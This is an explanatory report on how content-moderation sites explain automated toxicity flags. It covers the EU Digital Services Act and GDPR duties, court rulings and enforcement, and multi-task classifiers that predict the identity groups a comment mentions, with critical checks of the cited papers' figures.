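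A flag can survive the removal of either of two words that both contributed to it, as "Gay and queer people are welcome" showed, so the experimenter should record the change in score as well as the decision, and also try removing words together. A comment that scores just above the threshold, at 0.71 for example, may lose its flag after almost any edit. The experimenter should therefore check that removing the stated cause changes the score more than removing other words in the same comment. Deleting a word can also leave a garbled sentence unlike anything in the training data, and the score may then change because the text is odd. Replacing the word with a neutral one of the same kind is usually safer.

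An explanation can pass either test and fail the other. A printout of every weight in a large model would pass any intervention test, but few people could predict anything from it. On the parking thread, "the classifier flags insults" would have improved people's predictions, although it was false. A claim that people understand why a comment was flagged needs evidence from both tests.

The intervention test is harder to apply when the stated cause is a group rather than a word. Suppose a notice gives "attack on gay people" as the reason for flagging "Gay people are idiots". Changing "gay" to "tall" removes the flag, but this doesn't confirm the stated reason, because the edit changes both the group under attack and the vocabulary, and the toy classifier responds only to the vocabulary. To separate the two, the experimenter needs one comment that keeps the word without the attack, such as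 "I am a gay person, ask me anything", and another that attacks gay people without using any of the usual words for them. The toy classifier flags the first and misses the second.

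## What laws and platform rules require to be explained

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, sets out in detail what a site must tell people when it restricts their comments. The duty to give reasons applies to hosting services, which store what users post. Online platforms, which also spread those posts to the public, have further duties on complaints and reporting. Small companies are exempt from most of these further duties but must still give reasons. Newspapers may also avoid the platform duties, because under the Act's preamble a news site is not a platform if its comment section is only a minor feature.

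### The statement of reasons

Under Article 17, a hosting service must send a user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes, hides or demotes their comment, suspends their account or stops their payments. It must do so no later than the day of the restriction. The duty applies whether the service considers the comment illegal or only against its own terms. The service does not have to send a statement if it has no contact details for the user, or if the post is deceptive advertising sent in bulk.

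Suppose a site deletes "I am a gay person, ask me anything" because the toy classifier scored it 0.81. Article 17 lists six items, five of which apply here:

| Required item | Possible wording for this comment |
|---|---|
| (a) The restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the territory it covers | "We have permanently removed your comment in all countries." |
| (b) The facts behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether someone reported the comment | "Nobody reported your comment. We found it while checking new posts." |
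| (c) Any use of automated means to find the comment or take the decision | "Our software detected and removed it." |
| (d) For allegedly illegal content, the law in question and why the comment breaks it | None, because the site is enforcing its own rules |
| (e) For a breach of the site's terms, the rule in question and why the comment breaks it | "It broke rule 4 on hate speech because it attacks people for their sexual orientation." |
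| (f) How to challenge the decision | "You can complain to us, go to a certified dispute body or go to court." |

The wording for item (e) is false, because the comment attacks nobody. A site could easily send it anyway, since software can attach the same sentence to every comment that scores above 0.7. Item (c) requires the site to disclose that it used software, but doesn't expressly require it to explain how the software reached its result. Article 17 doesn't mention scores or words, though a lawyer could argue that the score, or the word "gay" that raised it, is one of the facts the site relied on and belongs under item (b).

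The statement must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and must allow the author to use the remedies in item (f) effectively. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the law provides no benchmark for this standard, so platforms themselves decide how much detail to give.

A statement of reasons can meet all these requirements, and be true, without revealing what caused the flag. Suppose the site removes "Gay people are idiots" and writes that the comment broke the rule against attacking people for their sexual orientation. The commenter receives a correct reason and can dispute it. But the toy classifier flagged the comment almost entirely because of the word "gay", and nobody could detect this bias by reading the statement.

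This gap matters less in a single appeal, because the reviewer has to decide whether the comment broke the rule, and that doesn't depend on what the classifier responded to. The author of the harmless comment can win by pointing out that it attacks nobody. Knowing what triggered the flag matters more to an author who wants to rephrase a comment, and to an engineer or auditor who wants to prevent more wrong flags.

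### Complaints and error rates

Article 20 gives authors at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint contains sufficient grounds, and it must send a reasoned reply either way. Qualified staff must supervise these replies, and the platform may not rely on automation alone. The Act doesn't impose the same condition on the original removal, so a person might not be involved until the author complains. It also doesn't specify how closely staff must look at each complaint.

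Authors can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. This is free or requires a nominal fee. The decision doesn't bind the platform, but authors can still go to court.

*DSA appeals do they work*, an analysis of platforms' own reports, suggests that complaining is often worthwhile. Very large platforms that disclosed outcomes fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of the 45.3 million decisions they reviewed in the second half of 2025, or 39.1%. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of the total. People presumably complain more often when they think they have a good case, so this share should not be read as the error rate for all removals.

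Article 15 requires all but small services to report on their moderation at least once a year. The reports must describe any automated tools, state their precise purposes and give indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets common templates to make the reports comparable.

These reports don't have to give separate error rates for comments about different groups, so a site can truthfully report a low false positive rate even if its classifier flags every harmless comment that mentions gay people. The largest platforms must report accuracy separately for each official EU language. This may reveal poor performance in Maltese, for example, but not a tendency to flag harmless comments about one group.

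### What platforms write in practice

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the database revolutionary because it records individual decisions, while earlier reports gave only totals over six months or more. But the records contain little detail, and the free-text explanations are often formulaic and machine-generated. Ranucci and colleagues cite an estimate from the same paper that more than 99.8% of statements rely on a platform's own terms rather than on a law.

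Ranucci and colleagues review other research with similar findings. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found that platforms rarely filled in the optional fields for extra detail. In another study, nearly half the platforms gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category. Two researchers matched 100 of TikTok's statements to the most relevant clauses in its terms. They found that both the statements and the clauses were often broad, and many were catch-all phrases.

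Ranucci and colleagues think the design of the database is partly to blame. A platform must assign each decision to one of 17 categories, three of which are catch-alls. If it removes the comment "Gay people are idiots", it could accurately choose either "illegal or harmful speech" or "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", because a comment that breaks the hate speech rule also breaks the terms. The team recommends more compulsory fields and different categories for different kinds of service.

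They also used the language model GPT-4.1 to sort passages from 447 policy documents into the 17 categories. The model gave 21.4% of its labels to the main catch-all category, often alongside a more specific one. This is weak evidence, because a human reader agreed with only about 30% of the model's labels in a sample of 75 passages. The overlap in the categories' published definitions is stronger evidence.

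The database leaves out the comments to protect privacy, so researchers can measure how detailed the reasons are, but they can't check whether a comment broke the rule, let alone what caused the flag.

### Enforcement against Meta

The European Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that a platform can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding changes. Meta did so in a case about reporting tools and appeals.

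In October 2025, the Commission provisionally found that users who appealed against moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram could not explain their reasons or provide evidence. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) describes the settlement of November 30, 2026. Meta will add a text box for explanations and let users attach up to three files. It will also cut the number of clicks needed to reach the tool for reporting illegal content from between 11 and 20 to two. The company has four months to make the changes.

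Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements") that the Commission has not concluded that Meta now complies with all the rules on reporting content. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored monitors online censorship, wants Meta to disclose who will review users' evidence and what part automation will play. She says her organisation documented more than 700 cases across Europe in 2026, and that account holders describe their attempts at redress under the DSA as largely unsuccessful. Meta's commitments on appeals concern what users can tell Meta and don't oblige it to give fuller reasons for its decisions.

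Commenters may not be able to enforce the DSA themselves. According to Peers, case law has not clarified whether individuals can sue a platform for breaching it.

### A right to an explanation under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, may entitle some authors to know more than which rule was applied. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Companies may make such decisions only under certain conditions, such as when a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

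In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU decided what this information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the firm's information suggested that she was creditworthy, although the assessment had found the opposite. An expert for that court thought she should receive the mathematical formula and the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor.

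The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. Telling her how much different data would have changed the result could be enough. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. If a company believes the explanation contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

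For our comment, an explanation of this kind might be: "Without the word 'gay', your comment would have scored 0.21 instead of 0.81, and we would not have removed it." Unlike "you broke rule 4", this identifies a cause. The words "actually applied" suggest that an explanation must be faithful as well as easy to understand.

It is uncertain whether this right extends to people whose comments are removed, because the effect may be too small. The GDPR's preamble gives automated recruitment and the refusal of online credit as examples of significant decisions, and losing one comment is usually less serious. The case is stronger for someone who loses an account they need for work. In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to the social network X, whose software had restricted the visibility of an account that a Dutch man used professionally.

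For Article 22 to apply, the decision must also be solely automated. A site might avoid it by having a moderator confirm each removal, but perhaps not if the moderator simply follows the score. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when entering into or ending a contract with someone. A publisher that deletes every comment an outside classifier scores above a threshold relies on the score just as heavily. But removing a comment doesn't usually end a contract, so the analogy may fail.

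Another difference between credit scoring and moderation is that Dun & Bradstreet used personal data to predict a person's behaviour, whereas a toxicity classifier assesses a text. A comment posted under someone's name is probably personal data, and this one reveals the commenter's sexual orientation, which the GDPR specially protects. But the judgment doesn't address software that classifies what people write.

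### Rules outside the EU

The Santa Clara Principles are voluntary standards that academics and civil society groups first published in 2018. Their requirements for notices resemble those in Article 17 of the DSA. A company that removes a post should identify the post, cite the specific clause it broke, and explain how the company detected it and how to appeal. Appeals should be reviewed by a person who took no part in the first decision, a stricter requirement than the DSA's staff supervision. A 2021 revision encourages companies to publish data on the accuracy of their systems and to admit outside auditors. But a company can follow the principles on notices without identifying what in a post triggered its classifier.

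Florida went further in a 2021 law, Senate Bill 7072. It requires large platforms to give users a thorough rationale for removing a post and a thorough explanation of any algorithms that flagged it. Users can claim up to $100,000 in damages. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that the requirement to explain each removal was probably unconstitutional, because it would burden platforms too heavily. The judges noted that YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in one quarter. The US Supreme Court set aside the ruling in 2024 and sent the case back for a fuller analysis, without deciding whether the law was valid.

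### Should platforms have to explain more?

The Court of Justice reasoned in Dun & Bradstreet that people can't effectively contest an automated decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. This argument has less force in moderation, where knowing which rule was applied is often enough to contest a removal. A better argument for requiring sites to explain more than the rule is that citing only the rule allows faults in classifiers to persist. If a thousand people win appeals after a site removes comments in which they mention being gay, each of them sees only one mistake, and no one finds the pattern without learning that the same word caused all the flags.

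The appeals court in the Florida case accepted the objection that explanations would cost too much. Software could identify influential words even at YouTube's scale, since the simplest method is to delete each word in turn and score the comment again. Checking that the results are correct and that authors can understand them would cost more. A small forum that bought its classifier from another company may not be able to do either.

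Explanations might also help people evade the rules. A troll who learns that the word "gay" caused a flag can write "g4y" and repeat the insult. Trolls can already post variants until one gets through, so an explanation would mainly save them time. It could save spammers a lot of time, but under the DSA's exception for deceptive bulk advertising, platforms already don't have to give many of them an explanation.

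The objection about accuracy is harder to answer. If the law required platforms to state the cause of a flag, a platform could give a plausible but false one, and neither the comment's author nor a judge could detect this by reading it. A false cause may do more harm than just citing a rule, because the author may spend the appeal arguing about a word that didn't affect the decision.

All three objections are weaker when the explanation goes to regulators or auditors instead of to every author. Regulators and auditors can examine a sample of comments, they have no reason to evade the rules, and with access to the classifier they can run the intervention test on a stated cause. The largest platforms must already explain their algorithms to regulators and undergo independent audits, as Peers notes. Smaller platforms don't have these duties under the DSA.

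## Predicting toxicity and the groups mentioned in one model

To explain a flag beyond naming the rule a comment broke, a platform needs a classifier that returns more than a toxicity score. Multi-task learning can produce one by training a single model to make several predictions from shared internal layers. In *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2020) trained a model that scores a comment's toxicity and also predicts which of nine groups it mentions. A 2019 version of the paper was titled *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias*.

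They wanted to reduce false positives on harmless comments about groups that people often attack. They expected that a model that also had to recognise "gay" as the name of a group would be less likely to treat the word as a sign of toxicity.

### From words to ten scores

The model processes a comment in five steps.

1. It looks up each word in two ready-made collections, GloVe and FastText, and joins the two results into a word embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses.
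2. Two layers of long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) process the words in order. An LSTM updates its internal state at every word, so the state depends on the words before it. These layers are bidirectional, which means that one network runs forwards, another runs backwards, and the model joins their states. The result for word number m, written h_m, therefore depends on the words on both sides.
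3. An attention layer gives each word a weight, a_m, and uses the weights to average the states into one list of numbers for the whole comment, h. The weights add up to 1, and W_a stands for numbers that the model learns in training:

   a_m = exp(tanh(W_a h_m)) / Σ_j exp(tanh(W_a h_j)), and h = Σ_m a_m h_m.

4. Two fully connected ("dense") layers turn h into the final representation, h^f, a list of 512 numbers.
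5. Ten outputs each turn h^f into a score with the logistic function, σ, using their own weights and constant. One output is the toxicity score, ŷ. The other nine, ŷ¹ to ŷ⁹, are scores for the groups:

   ŷ = σ(w_t · h^f + b_t)

   ŷ^k = σ(w_k · h^f + b_k), for k = 1 to 9.

The nine labels are male, female, homosexual, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, black, white, and psychiatric or mental illness. Vaidya and colleagues also tried giving each task its own dense layers, but the model did best when the tasks shared everything up to the last step.

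The identity outputs predict whether a comment mentions a group, regardless of whether it attacks that group. "I am a gay person, ask me anything" and "Gay people are idiots" should therefore both get a high score for the label "homosexual".

### What the training rewards

Training reduces a loss, a number that grows as the model's scores move away from the labels. For a single score the loss is the cross-entropy, J, which equals −ln(score) if the label is yes and −ln(1 − score) if it is no. The loss for the whole model adds these up over all comments, numbered n:

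L = Σ_n β_n [ α J(ŷ_n, y_n) + (1 − α) Σ_k J(ŷ_n^k, y_n^k) ].

Here y_n is the toxicity label and y_n^k the label for group k. The task weight α sets how much toxicity counts relative to each identity. Vaidya and colleagues tried several values and chose 0.6. The comment weight β_n is normally 1, but 3 for a non-toxic comment that mentions one of the groups.

Suppose that during training the model gives "I am a gay person, ask me anything" a toxicity score of 0.81, and its identity scores are 0.9 for "homosexual" and 0.01 for each of the other eight groups. The toxicity error is −ln(0.19), or 1.66, and the identity errors add up to 0.19. The loss for this comment is 3 × (0.6 × 1.66 + 0.4 × 0.19), or about 3.2. Lowering the toxicity score to 0.20 would reduce the loss by 2.6, compared with only 0.9 if the comment had the ordinary weight of 1. The triple weight therefore makes training push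 the model much harder to stop flagging such comments.

A developer could use the triple weight without any identity outputs. It requires only that someone has recorded which training comments mention a group.

The training data were the 1,804,874 Civil Comments that Jigsaw released for its competition. People had labelled the groups mentioned in only 405,130 of them. For the other 1.4 million, more than three quarters of the total, Vaidya and colleagues trained a similar model without the attention layer and used its predictions as labels. They don't report how accurate these predictions were. A wrong label would train the model to misidentify the groups mentioned, and could presumably also give the triple weight to the wrong comment.

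### Results

The researchers split the comments into five parts and trained each model five times, holding back a different part each time. They compared their model with several that predicted only toxicity. Three of these used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM, and the table below includes the best of the three. Both types of model could use attention. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

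| Model | Generalized mean of bias AUCs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8999 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.9316 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Bidirectional LSTM with attention | 0.9322 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Bidirectional GRU with attention | 0.9325 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Toxicity and five toxicity subtypes | 0.9317 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
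| Toxicity and nine identities | 0.9407 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The model with identity outputs did best on every measure, with a statistically significant advantage over the best baseline in all four columns. BPSN AUC, which falls when harmless comments about a group outscore toxic comments on other subjects, rose by about 5 to 7% on average. Subgroup AUC, which compares toxic and harmless comments about the same group, rose by 3 to 5% for comments about homosexual, black, Muslim and Jewish people.

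These gains are hard to reconcile with the table. Vaidya and colleagues define the generalized mean as a summary of the nine Subgroup AUCs. If four of nine similar values rise by 3% and the rest stay the same, the summary should rise by about 1.3%, but it rose by only 0.9%. Either some of the other groups did worse, or the reported summary includes other measures, as the competition's own score did. The gains for individual groups appear only in charts, so this is difficult to check. The paper also doesn't report BNSP AUC, which would show whether the model had become more likely to miss attacks on particular groups.

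A small test with template sentences is reassuring on that point. The researchers inserted six identity words into seven harmless and seven toxic templates, including "I am a gay person, ask me anything". Their model never scored a harmless sentence above 0.40 or a toxic one below 0.80. But most of the toxic templates were blunt, such as "I hate all gay people", so the test gives little evidence of how the model scores indirect attacks.

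To show that a small gain in AUC matters in practice, Vaidya and colleagues estimated how many harmless comments it might affect. They multiplied the 191,671 comments that mention one of the nine groups by 14.44% to get 27,677 non-toxic comments, but 14.44% is the toxic share. The non-toxic share in their data table is 85.56%, which gives about 164,000 comments, nearly six times as many. The error doesn't affect the AUCs, and it understates how many comments could benefit. Neither figure shows how many false positives the model avoided, because that depends on the threshold.

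### Identity outputs or triple weights?

The model differs from the bidirectional LSTM with attention in at least two ways. It has identity outputs, and its loss gives triple weight to harmless comments that mention a group. To find out which of these helped, the researchers would have needed four models, but they report only two. (They don't describe the loss of the baseline, which presumably used ordinary weights.)

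| | Ordinary weights | Triple weight |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity output only | 0.9322 | not reported |
| Toxicity and identity outputs | not reported | 0.9407 |

The control that predicts toxicity subtypes comes closest to separating the effect of the identity outputs from that of the triple weight. It has the same structure as the identity model, but its extra outputs are severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity attack. Its generalized mean of 0.9317 is no better than that of an LSTM with a single output, so simply adding outputs isn't enough. If the control also used the triple weight, the comparison would be good evidence that the identity outputs help. But Vaidya and colleagues don't say which loss it used. If it used ordinary weights, the triple weight could account for the whole gain. The researchers attribute the gain partly to the custom loss and the attention layer.

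The triple weight is a serious rival explanation because it counteracts the imbalance that Dixon and colleagues blamed for this bias. About 19% of the comments that mention gay people are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. If each harmless one counts three times, the toxic share falls to about 7%, and the word "gay" is no longer a sign of toxicity. The same weight works poorly for comments that mention Christians, because only 5.6% of them are toxic to begin with. It reduces that share to about 2%, so the model may learn to treat the word "Christian" as a sign that a comment is harmless.

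*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) proposes reducing discrimination through weights alone, adapted to each group. A comment with label y and identity information z gets the weight Q(y)/P(y|z). P(y|z) is the estimated probability of that label given the identity information, and Q(y) is the share of comments that should have the label, whichever group they mention. With Q set at 8% for toxic comments, a harmless comment about gay people would count 2.7 times as much as a toxic one. Among comments about Christians, toxic ones would count more than harmless ones.

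### Why the named group doesn't explain the score

The toxicity score depends on h^f, w_t and b_t, not on any of the identity scores, so an identity score can't be the reason for it. But if a site shows a moderator "toxicity 0.81" and "mentions gay people 0.95" for our comment, the moderator may well take the second result as the reason for the first.

After training, the toxicity score does not depend on the identity scores. Suppose the representation h^f had two numbers instead of 512, and they were (2, 1). If the toxicity output has weights of 1 and 0.45 and a constant of −1, its total is 2 + 0.45 − 1 = 1.45, and the score is 0.81. If the output for gay people has weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.5, its total is 3, and the score is 0.95. If an engineer changed that second constant to −6.5, the identity score would fall to 0.05, but the toxicity score would still be 0.81. Deleting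 all nine identity outputs would not change which comments are flagged either.

The model computes both scores from the same shared representation, and neither score is computed from the other. The word "gay" may have raised both, but an auditor can confirm this only by replacing the word and scoring the comment again. At most, the identity score can help the auditor choose which word to replace.

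Identity labels affect every toxicity score the model produces, even for comments that mention no identity group, because training on those labels helps shape the shared layers. Knowing this can help an engineer decide how to train the next model, but it doesn't explain to a commenter why one comment was flagged and another wasn't.

The attention weights don't solve the problem either. Vaidya and colleagues expect that in "gay people are gross and universally hated", the toxicity task will focus on "gross and universally hated" and the identity task on "gay". But in their equations, all ten outputs share one set of attention weights, so a high weight on "gay" could matter mainly to the identity output. The weights also can't strongly favor one word, because tanh keeps each word's score between −1 and 1, which limits any word to about 7.4 times the weight of another. In a comment of 51 words,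 the average length in this dataset, a single word can receive at most 13% of the total weight.

Parallel outputs can also contradict each other. *Multi-Task Learning with Sentiment, Emotion, and Target Detection to Recognize Hate Speech* (Plaza-del-Arco, Halat and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that detects hateful or offensive tweets and separately predicts whether the target is an individual, a group or something else. The model correctly flagged an angry tweet about "the muslim ruling class" but found no target. This could happen because the flag didn't depend on the target output.

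Vaidya and colleagues didn't present their model as an explanation. They evaluated only its toxicity scores, so their paper doesn't show how often the model's identity outputs match the right group. They left interpretable methods for finding the words that trigger a toxicity score to future work.

Developers can build a model in which a named feature does affect the decision. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict a set of human-readable concepts and then compute the final answer from those predictions. A person can correct a concept and see whether the answer changes. The paper also tested an ordinary multi-task model, with the concepts as extra outputs. It was about as accurate as the bottleneck model but did "not support concept interventions", which is the same limitation that the identity outputs have. However, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck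 in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the internal numbers that represent a concept can also carry other information about the input, so the answer may depend on more than the named concept.

A bottleneck made of the nine identity labels would work badly for moderation, because toxicity would depend entirely on which groups a comment mentions. That is the bias Vaidya and colleagues wanted to remove. The concepts would instead have to describe what the comment does to the group, such as insulting or threatening it. A fair toxicity score should depend as little as possible on the mere mention of a group, but reducing that dependence also reduces how much the mention can explain a flag.

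### Later studies

Several teams have since tested extra outputs, some with BERT, a transformer network trained on large amounts of general text and then adapted to a task. In *Domain Adaptation Multi-task Deep Neural Network for Mitigating Unintended Bias*, Faal, Yu and Schmitt used BERT on the Civil Comments data and added five tasks that together cover 24 identities. In *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024) did something similar with a smaller training set of 100,000 comments. In *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection*, Kumar and Kumar (2021) added toxicity subtypes to an LSTM and to another kind of network.

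The table compares models with and without the extra outputs. Scores from different rows aren't directly comparable, because the teams used different data splits and measures.

| Study | Extra outputs | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaidya and colleagues | nine identities, plus triple weight | generalized mean AUC | 0.9322 | 0.9407 |
| Vaidya and colleagues | toxicity subtypes | generalized mean AUC | 0.9322 | 0.9317 |
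| Kumar and Kumar (LSTM) | toxicity subtypes | generalized mean AUC | 0.9347 | 0.9359 |
| Faal and colleagues | 24 identities | generalized mean AUC | 0.9508 | 0.9567 |
| Schäfer and colleagues | 24 identities | F1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2019 data | type of target | average F1 | 0.777 | 0.788 |
| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2021 data | type of target | average F1 | 0.790 | 0.785 |

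The best support for identity outputs comes from Faal and colleagues, because their loss doesn't give extra weight to harmless comments about groups. Their multi-task model had a higher BPSN AUC than ordinary BERT for all five categories of identity, with the largest gain for sexual orientation, from 0.926 to 0.952. Part of that gain may come from further pretraining on the comments, which ordinary BERT didn't have. The generalized means in the table avoid this problem because both models had the further pretraining. However, the multi-task model also had a different training schedule, with two rounds on the identity tasks before any training on toxicity labels.

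Schäfer and colleagues found that predicting the groups mentioned in a comment didn't improve toxicity detection. They also tried the opposite, adversarial training, which changes the shared layers to make the identity predictions worse. F1 barely changed, staying at 0.63 to 0.64 in most versions. When they trained models without any comments about religion and tested them on such comments, removing identity information raised F1 slightly, from 0.57 to 0.59. This suggests that a toxicity classifier may need less information about particular groups. But they ran each model only once, and F1 on all comments could stay the same while false positives for one group fell, so their result doesn't refute Faal and colleagues' finding on bias.

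The two studies' results also differ on toxicity detection itself. Faal and colleagues report that F1 rose from 0.81 to 0.88 with the identity tasks, far above the 0.64 that Schäfer and colleagues obtained with BERT on comments from the same source. The amount of training data can't explain much of this gap, since Schäfer and colleagues' F1 rose by only about 0.015 when they used more than three times as many comments. The size of any benefit is uncertain until someone repeats both experiments on the same data split.

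Unlike Vaidya and colleagues, Schäfer and colleagues evaluated the identity outputs. Their model was good at detecting whether a comment mentioned any group, with an F1 of 0.90 when they inferred this from the 24 specific outputs. It was much worse at identifying the specific group, with an average F1 of 0.39. Rare groups count as much as common ones in that average, so a model limited to nine common groups would probably do better. Still, a site that showed these predictions next to its flags could often name the wrong group.

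On toxicity subtypes, Kumar and Kumar call their gains useful and Vaidya and colleagues found none, but their measured results are nearly the same. The gain of 0.0012 is small compared with the effect of routine design choices. Varying the LSTM's size, its word embeddings and whether training could adjust those embeddings produced scores between 0.9253 and 0.9347 on the same measure. That range is slightly wider than the gain Vaidya and colleagues reported for their own model, which is another reason to want the two missing models.

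An extra task may also help the worst-served group even if it doesn't name any group. *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023) uses BERT's original pretraining exercise, guessing hidden words, as the second task. Predicting the next word worked less well on a small version of Civil Comments, and according to the paper, not every extra task helps.

Studies of hate speech on Twitter found modest and uneven gains in detection, and they didn't measure bias between groups. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that the target output helped on one year's data but not on the next. In *AngryBERT*, Awal, Cao and colleagues (2021) added emotion and target tasks to BERT and raised F1 by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points on three datasets, but the best combination of tasks differed between datasets. They suggest that the predicted target and emotion could offer "some form of explainability".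 Their evidence is a set of example tweets with the model's predictions, which they didn't test with readers. The tasks share some layers, but each has its own final output, so the predicted target doesn't determine the hate speech label.

Developers still use this design. Unitary trained *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, part of the Detoxify library and one of the possible replacements for Perspective, to predict the same nine identity labels as extra outputs. The model scored 0.936 on the competition's bias measure, but Unitary gives no result for the same model without the identity labels. *Retriv at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025) describes a competition on Bangla social media posts in which one task was to predict the type of hate, its severity and its target together. The possible targets were individuals, organizations, communities and society, so a moderator couldn't tell which community a post attacked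 even from a correct prediction.

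## Separate toxicity outputs for each target group

A model can give each group its own toxicity score instead of predicting toxicity and the group side by side. In *Same Same, But Different*, Gupta, Lee and colleagues (2023) built a model with separate toxicity outputs for all comments, comments about men, and comments about women.

The model has a separate output for each group because people attack different groups in different ways. A single classifier mostly learns the patterns that fit the largest group in its data, so it may miss a demeaning term that people use only against a smaller one. Training a separate classifier for each group avoids that problem, but each classifier then has fewer examples and can't learn from attacks on other groups, even though "I hate" is hostile whichever group follows.

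The model combines the two approaches. DistilBERT, a small transformer that the researchers left unchanged, turns each comment into a list of numbers. A shared layer of 512 units processes every comment and passes its output to three branches, each of which has its own layers and produces a score between 0 and 1.

### Label contamination

Ordinary multi-task learning needs a label for every comment in every branch. Researchers have often filled in the missing labels by marking a comment about one group as harmless to all the others. In Conditional Multi-Task Learning, Gupta and colleagues instead give a branch a label only when the comment is about its group.

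| Comment | Ordinary label, men | Ordinary label, women | Conditional label, men | Conditional label, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate men" | toxic | non-toxic | toxic | none |
| "I hate women" | non-toxic | toxic | none | toxic |
| "I love men" | non-toxic | non-toxic | non-toxic | none |
| "I hate everybody" | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic |

In the women branch, "I hate men" is labeled non-toxic because it doesn't attack women. This label trains the branch to give a low score to a sentence that begins "I hate", so the score for "I hate women" is likely to fall too. Gupta and colleagues call this label contamination.

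Contamination affects much of their training data, which consists of 48,588 Civil Comments about men, women or both. Of these, 7,099 are toxic, and the paper's counts imply that 2,539 of those are about men only. With ordinary labels, the women branch therefore trains on 36% of all toxic comments as if they were harmless, and the men branch on 44%.

The conditional method skips these comments when it calculates a branch's loss. For group k,

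L_k = Σ w(y_n) J(ŷ_n^k, y_n), summed only over the comments n that are about group k.

J is the cross-entropy between a score and its label, as in the model of Vaidya and colleagues. The weight w(y_n) compensates for the rarity of toxic comments. In the branch for women, the weight is about 3.6 for a toxic comment and 0.6 for a harmless one.

Suppose the women branch gives "I hate men" a score of 0.7 during training. With the ordinary label, the error before weighting is −ln(0.3), or about 1.2, and training reduces it by pushing the score down. With the conditional loss, the comment adds nothing to the women branch's error. It still trains the men branch and the general branch, which update the shared layer, so the model can use what attacks on men and women have in common.

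### Higher recall, but not a smaller gap

The researchers compared their conditional model with three others. The first used entirely separate classifiers. The second, a cross-stitch model, let separate classifiers exchange information between their layers. The third, an ordinary multi-task model, had the same layers as the conditional model and differed only in its labels and loss, so this comparison is cleaner than the one Vaidya and colleagues reported. The table shows how each model did on comments about men and about women.

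| Model | Recall, men | Recall, women | Precision, men | Precision, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 23.8% | 23.6% | 56.9% | 56.4% |
| Cross-stitch | 13.3% | 4.6% | 67.0% | 69.1% |
| Ordinary multi-task | 4.2% | 2.8% | 47.7% | 46.7% |
| Conditional multi-task | 28.7% | 31.2% | 55.9% | 53.7% |

The conditional model caught more of the toxic comments about each group than the other three models did, but it still missed more than two thirds of them. It has 56% fewer trainable weights than the separate classifiers. All four models classified about 86% of comments correctly, hardly better than the 85% that a model would reach by never flagging anything.

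The conditional model may improve on the separate classifiers partly because it flags comments more readily. It flagged 4.9% of harmless comments about women, compared with 2.9% for the separate classifier. The paper reports results only at a threshold of 0.5 and gives no AUC, so it doesn't show whether a lower threshold would have given the separate classifiers similar recall.

The conditional model's recall was 2.5 points higher for women than for men, while the separate classifiers' recall differed by only 0.2 points between the two groups. Men are the smaller group in this dataset and their recall improved less, although the paper's abstract says that recall improved for the minority group in particular. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their loss function isn't designed to equalize results across groups, and that recall can rise for every group while rising most for the largest.

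These figures are also less certain than they look. The paper separately reports the share of comments that each branch got right and wrong, and those shares imply different recalls:

| Model | Recall, men | Recall, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 23.8% | 18.9% | 4.9 points |
| Ordinary multi-task | 11.8% | 9.7% | 2.1 points |
| Conditional multi-task | 29.0% | 31.7% | 2.7 points |

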